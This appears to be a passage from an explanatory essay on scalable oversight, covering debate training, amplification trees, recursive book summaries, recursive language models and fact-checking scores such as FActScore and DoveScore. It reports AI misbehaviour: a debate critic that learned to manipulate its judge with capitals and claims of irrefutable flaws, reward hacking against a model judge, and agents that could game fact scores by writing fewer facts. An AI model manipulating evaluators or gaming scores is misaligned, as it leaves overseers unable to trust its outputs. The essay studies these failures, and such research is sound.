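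A plan can be stable even when its merit depends on all its parts working together. Plan Q might depend on four facts: the oven is free at night, it is large enough, the hospital wants its bread then, and the price covers the extra costs. All four are necessary, so $\rho$ is 4, the same as for the drug studies. But if a plan works only when forty pieces fit together, $\rho$ is 40. Joining the pieces two at a time lowers $\rho$ to 2, but adds so many levels that a trainer still needs about forty debates. As the number of necessary pieces grows into the thousands, the protocol loses its advantage over checking every piece.

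The prover needs only one stable argument, though, which needn't be the one that led it to the plan. Arthur could defend the forty-piece plan by showing that most of the thirty bakeries that tried something similar did well. If nobody has tried anything similar, Arthur may have no stable argument, and the protocol can reject the plan even if both AIs correctly judge it to be good.

### Attempts to train debaters

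In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full attempt to train language models in this protocol. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger model judged at the bottom. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In one debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim above them, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it had the passage.

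Guan and Hou correctly argue that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that training will find the right strategy, but their experiment is weak evidence against this protocol. The models had only one to eight billion parameters, and the smallest prover received at most 20 updates. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed before anyone tried to deceive them.

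A simpler kind of debate has had more success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes training a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a language-model judge. Without an opponent, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model's true accuracy peaked and then fell. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge rated it, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off. This closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's ratings alone and training on correct answers.

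But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capitals and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments that didn't limit the length of the critic's visible criticism, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to add a limit. They note that it may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case, only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. They compared the two methods on problems in code, logic and mathematics.

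### Messages that travel upwards

The DeepMind critic learned to be persuasive because training rewarded it. John Wentworth thought that a large tree could select persuasive messages even if everyone in it was trying to help. He imagined someone far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree produces many such messages, and the ones people find hardest to resist reach the root.

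The outcome depends heavily on how often people pass these messages on. Suppose one in a million of the ten trillion people at the bottom of Hugh's ten-level tree writes such a message. If each person above passes it on 10% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that one reaches the root. If each passes it on 20% of the time, about five of the root's twenty answers will be such messages.

Wentworth added that an answer may spread further if its author leaves out the evidence against it, which people tend to do unintentionally. Rohin Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he didn't think experience with real organisations showed that it was enough on its own to make teams useless.

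Another participant suggested using 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to supervise the rest and to train its members to reason better. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do that work too, and that it looked about as hard as the original alignment problem. When a third asked whether it would help if people in the tree could run experiments, Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He also thought copies of himself would probably watch out for persuasive messages, but he distrusted this thought because most people would think the same about copies of themselves and most would be wrong.

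Voting gives some protection at the bottom of the tree. If several copies answer the same question separately, a message that only one copy in a million would write loses the vote. Discarding long or badly formatted answers, as Meyerson and colleagues did, might remove others. But if a message gets past the bottom level, all the copies voting at the next level read it, and an argument that persuades one of them is likely to persuade the rest.

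## Experiments in judging a whole from its parts

Researchers have used film reviews, novels and biographies to test how well people and language models judge a whole when each works on one piece. Such a text can have a meaning that isn't in any single sentence. These texts make good test material because someone can read the whole text and determine the right answer, whereas a bakery owner has to wait a year to learn whether a plan was good.

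### One step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested people on claims about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The same expert argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to undermine each step.

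The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and said how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and said how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. Of the trees judged with arguments, 49 had enough judgments to analyse, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At the best settings, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. It was right on 34 of the 49, or 69%, while rejecting everything would have scored 51%.

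One mistaken judgment could get a sound claim rejected, just as it could get a flawless plan rejected in Hugh's tree. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, so judges who independently accept 81% of sound steps would pass only about 41% of sound trees, close to the 10 in 24 that passed here.

The 69% is also optimistic, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' ratings, and how high a rating a step needed, after seeing the data. Three other settings they report gave between 55% and 67%. Shorter arguments, with quotations directly under the main claim and no subclaims, reached 65% at their own best settings, so it is unclear whether the extra level of splitting helped.

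At one intermediate setting, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so had no way to point out the missing link.

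At the same setting, the group rejected twelve true claims, and in six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review includes a paragraph about a decent woman named Ruth, who meets one unpleasant stranger after another. Ought points out that the paragraph as a whole is favourable, although no single sentence in it reveals much about how good the film is. An expert who wants to prove that the reviewer liked the film therefore has no short passage to quote. This is a small case of merit of the whole, and the method missed it even though anyone who read the paragraph would have understood it. The researchers expected larger trees to work better.

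The experts worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited trees of this size. Some judges also worked on several steps of the same tree. More importantly, nobody judged a complete two-level argument, so the experiment can't show which mistakes came from splitting the argument and which came from hasty judges or the 200-character limit on quoted text.

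### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a tree to train a model as well as to judge its work. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and the books in their training data averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining. At each step, the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, or as much of them as would fit.

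The training was close to approval training with an amplified overseer. People compared two summaries of the same input, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser learned to write summaries that the second model predicted people would prefer. No reward passed from one node to another. A person judging the summary of a whole book read only the few model-written summaries directly beneath it. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if the person had read the book.

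For the final test, they did pay people to read the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. The model had seen none of these books. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse.

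The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008. The best human summary starts with his school days in Hawaii and covers his marriage and campaigns. Wu and colleagues found that the model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Some errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the node was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A slightly longer passage would have included the missing fact.

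Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment accumulate over a whole book. Suppose each of 200 passages contains one such sign, and each node has room for the ten most important things in its passage. Every node correctly leaves the sign out, so the root receives good summaries that omit the book's main theme. A second pass could recover the theme with little work by asking each of 200 helpers whether anyone in their passage behaves resentfully, then passing up a count. But somebody would have to suspect resentment before asking, just as Hugh had to suspect that the time of day mattered.

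Raters also compared each summary only with the summaries beneath it in the tree, so they could not penalise mistakes carried up from lower levels. People who had read the books gave the full summaries lower marks than raters gave the individual pieces, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. They would have preferred raters to use the lower summaries as an aid and check the book when something looked wrong, but the model's short context window made that impractical.

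Training at the upper levels also went badly. A model trained on only the first part of each tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on full trees was worse than the one before. So the poor average rating reflects some mixture of splitting the task, weak training and the limits of a 2021 model, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

### Models that can hold the whole text

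GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, can take in 272,000 tokens, over 130 times as many as Wu and colleagues' model. That is enough to read most novels without splitting them. But models tend to give worse answers as a text gets longer, even when it fits within the limit, so splitting may still help.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps the input text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model sees the text's length and a short sample of it. It then writes code that can search the text, split it and call further copies of a model on the pieces, thousands of times in a loop if necessary. This is much like the use of pointers in Hubinger's strong HCH.

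The table gives their results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper in the recursive runs. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | What the answer depends on | GPT-5 given the text directly | With code but no helpers | With one level of helpers | With up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | A few of 1,000 documents | 0 (text too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| CodeQA | A few files of a program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
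| OOLONG | Nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on merit that lies in combinations. Those texts are only 32,000 tokens long, so GPT-5 could read every entry at once, and it still failed almost completely. The same model with code and helpers scored 76. So a tree can judge something that its own members can't judge by reading the whole. But more than half of that improvement came from the code alone, and the test has only 20 questions. Each question also includes the rule for which pairs count. The program could loop over all the pairs because this rule, like the rules of chess, specifies how the pieces combine.

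On BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang and colleagues also tried an agent, similar to the book summariser, that summarised what it had read whenever it ran out of room. It scored 70.5, although an even smaller model wrote its summaries, so the comparison isn't quite fair. They argue that summarising assumes some early details can safely be forgotten, which isn't true when a question needs nearly all of them.

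A second set of results shows how much depends on where the model splits a problem. LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with recursion. Recursion raised its score from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic, but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model hints on how to split the problems, its scores with recursion rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, both better than the model alone. The helpers hadn't changed, so the system's earlier failure in those two subjects was at the root, where it decided what to ask them.

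*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve has a recursive split, and that splitting can exponentially reduce the text a model must hold at one time. If each call can hold $S$ units, the recursive system can solve problems that take about $e^{cS}$ steps for some constant $c$, while a single model would have to hold a text of about that length. The theorem guarantees that a split exists, but not that a model will find it. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 usually didn't find a useful split without hints, even though such splits existed.

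Weaker models gained less from added levels of helpers. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66.0 on CodeQA with code alone and 44.0 with up to three levels of helpers. It made more programming errors than GPT-5 did, and helpers that wrote their own code added more. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may lose less accuracy when they read a long text directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test book summaries. Noticing that a marriage is going wrong in a book is very different from counting pairs of entries, and they say that harder and more natural tasks remain largely unexplored.

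### Counting true facts

Fact-checkers often split a text much further than a summariser does. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. "Rosa opened a bakery in Leeds in 1950" becomes three facts: Rosa opened a bakery, it was in Leeds, and it opened in 1950. The score is the share of facts that a trusted source supports:

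$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported}]$$

Here $y$ is the text, $A_y$ is the list of its atomic facts, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise.

Splitting sentences into individual facts helps here because about 40% of the sentences written by the ChatGPT of 2023 mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on each sentence would have been crude. When the facts were checked individually, 58.3% had support in Wikipedia. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, and an automatic version of the score estimated the human result with an error below 2%.

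The formula gives every fact the same weight and checks each one separately. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps the equal weights. In terms of Hugh's plans, the score has terms for single choices but none for pairs or larger groups. A text that is false as a whole can therefore get a perfect score.

Suppose these four events happened at Hugh's bakery, in this order:

1. The oven broke down.
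2. The bread arrived late for a week.
3. The hospital cancelled its contract.
4. Hugh dismissed his night baker.

In the original order, Hugh lost the contract because the oven broke down, and the baker lost his job because the night work had gone. Moving the last sentence to the front changes the story: "Hugh dismissed his night baker. The oven broke down. The bread arrived late for a week. The hospital cancelled its contract." A reader will now conclude that Hugh got rid of the one person who could look after the oven and lost the hospital through his own fault. Every sentence is still true, so four helpers who check one sentence each will give the text a score of 100%.

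### Two people with one name

Language models produce such texts without being asked to. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave models passages about a name and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat, an open model, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth of a swimmer with the death of an American football coach. The biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact, even though it describes no real person.

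Chiang and Lee repaired the score by adding a step that groups the facts a reader would take to be about the same person. They then check every fact in a group against only the Wikipedia page that best fits that group. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked as one person's life | People a reader would distinguish, per text | People the facts came from, per text |
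|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The extra step also reversed the ranking of two models. When each fact was scored separately, Llama scored higher than Tulu because it copied more sentences straight from its sources. But Tulu was better at telling people apart. A trainer who used the original score to choose between the models would have picked the one that misled readers more often.

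The repair took little work because the researchers knew what kind of connection to look for. When they automated it, GPT-3.5 counted the people in a text almost as well as the annotators did, but the automatic score for Llama was 86.4%, eight points too high. The repaired score also doesn't catch errors in other kinds of connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee left such cases to later work.

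### Adding a check on the order of events

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) studied false causes of this kind in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Their benchmark, MontageLie, starts from 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and literary texts. A language model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The language model then wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. People checked 200 of the new summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

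The task has four levels of difficulty, set by the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. In the story of Hugh's oven, moving the last of four sentences to the front reverses three of the six pairs, or 50%. At the hardest level, only 5% to 15% of pairs are reversed, which for ten events means three to six of the 45 pairs.

An evaluator had to give the correct summary a higher score than the lie. The measure, AUC, is 50 for guessing and 100 for always ranking the two correctly. Methods that split the summary into smaller pieces scored lower. FActScore, which checks atomic facts, got 50.45 using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Two methods that check whole sentences averaged about 56 and 57. When GPT-4o-mini read the whole source and summary and gave one overall rating, it got 64.23.

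Zheng and colleagues then built a score that splits the text but also checks the order:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

$S_E$ is the share of events that are true, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of pairs of true events that appear in the right order. $S_D$ is the share of descriptions that are true. Order doesn't matter for descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts". The weight $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events. The false story about Hugh's baker has four true events and no descriptions, but only half of its pairs of events are in the right order, so its score drops from 1 to 0.5.

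On the benchmark, the check on order raised the result from FActScore's 50.45 to 65.25, which is strong evidence that the missing interaction caused FActScore's failure. But asking the same model for an overall rating scored only one point lower, and at the hardest level it was slightly ahead, at 58.57 to 57.87. One likely reason is that a lie with 10% of its pairs reversed loses only a tenth of its event score. A few mistakes in checking the facts or sorting the events can easily hide a difference that small.

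All these results are poor, and they come from small models. In one family, overall ratings improved steadily with size, from 50.90 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 for one with 32 billion. A much stronger model might do well by simply reading both texts. It might also be better at sorting events, so we can't tell from this experiment which approach would gain more. Zheng and colleagues also used language models to write all the lies, and people who want to mislead may write them differently.

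### Checklists and overall ratings as rewards

These studies mostly compare ways of scoring finished texts. When a score is used as a training reward, the agent also learns to do whatever raises it. A trainer can ask a judge for a single overall rating, or have the judge score each item on a rubric (a checklist) separately and add up the scores. The better choice depends on how each method's errors behave over many ratings.

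Suppose a rubric consistently values Plan P at £5,000 and Plan Q at £3,000 because it has items for the oven and the contract but none for the two together. An overall judge who reads everything is right on average, with P at £5,000 and Q at £9,000, but each rating is typically off by £4,000 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, one pair of ratings puts Q ahead 76% of the time. Averaging 25 independent ratings of each plan raises that to more than 99.9%, while repeated use of the rubric still puts P ahead every time.

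A rubric is more accurate than an overall judgement when the merits simply add up and the plans are close in value. If one plan is worth £5,000 and another £5,500, the overall judge prefers the better one only 54% of the time, or 67% of the time with 25 ratings each. A complete rubric with accurate items identifies the better plan on the first scoring. More ratings help the overall judge only if his errors are random. If he reads both pages and still fails to connect them, his rating leaves out the connection, just as the rubric does.

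Agents can exploit both FActScore and DoveScore. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts, because the score measures the share of stated facts that are right and ignores what is missing. An agent that learned from it might write only that Rosa was a person who once lived in Leeds. DoveScore would give an agent a reason to avoid events and write only descriptions, because it doesn't check their order. An overall judge has no such fixed gaps but is easier to sway with confident prose.

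Raters of the book summaries had a list of criteria that included accuracy, coverage, coherence and whether the summary described larger themes. They then made one overall choice between two summaries, and that choice trained the model. Some of the criteria concerned the whole, but the summaries still came out as lists of events. This was partly because each rater could apply the criteria only to the few hundred words at one node, which was too little to judge whether the whole held together.

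### When the reader of the whole also misses it

In nearly all of these experiments, the right answer came from someone who had the whole text. Experts had read the film reviews, raters had read the novels, and Zheng and colleagues had the original order of events. The results therefore show how far judges with pieces fall short of a judge with everything, but not whether a tree can approve a strategy that its overseer would reject even after reading all of it. Plan S, the shop beside the shoe repairer, is such a strategy, because Hugh sees nothing good about the address even after reading the full plan. OOLONG-Pairs comes closer to testing this, since GPT-5 failed even when given the whole text, but there the question included the rule for combining the pieces.

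Chess could provide a better test. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could see the whole board, but they missed its move in 39 of the first 52 puzzles. Researchers could show such moves to other strong players, keep the ones they rate as mistakes, and give those positions to a tree of players who each judge one position without a chess engine. If the tree rated AlphaZero's moves above the players' own choices, it would have recognised merit that its best members couldn't see. A similar test for business would need old plans that experienced owners read in full and turned down, and that somebody else carried out. It would need many such plans, since some bad plans make money by luck.
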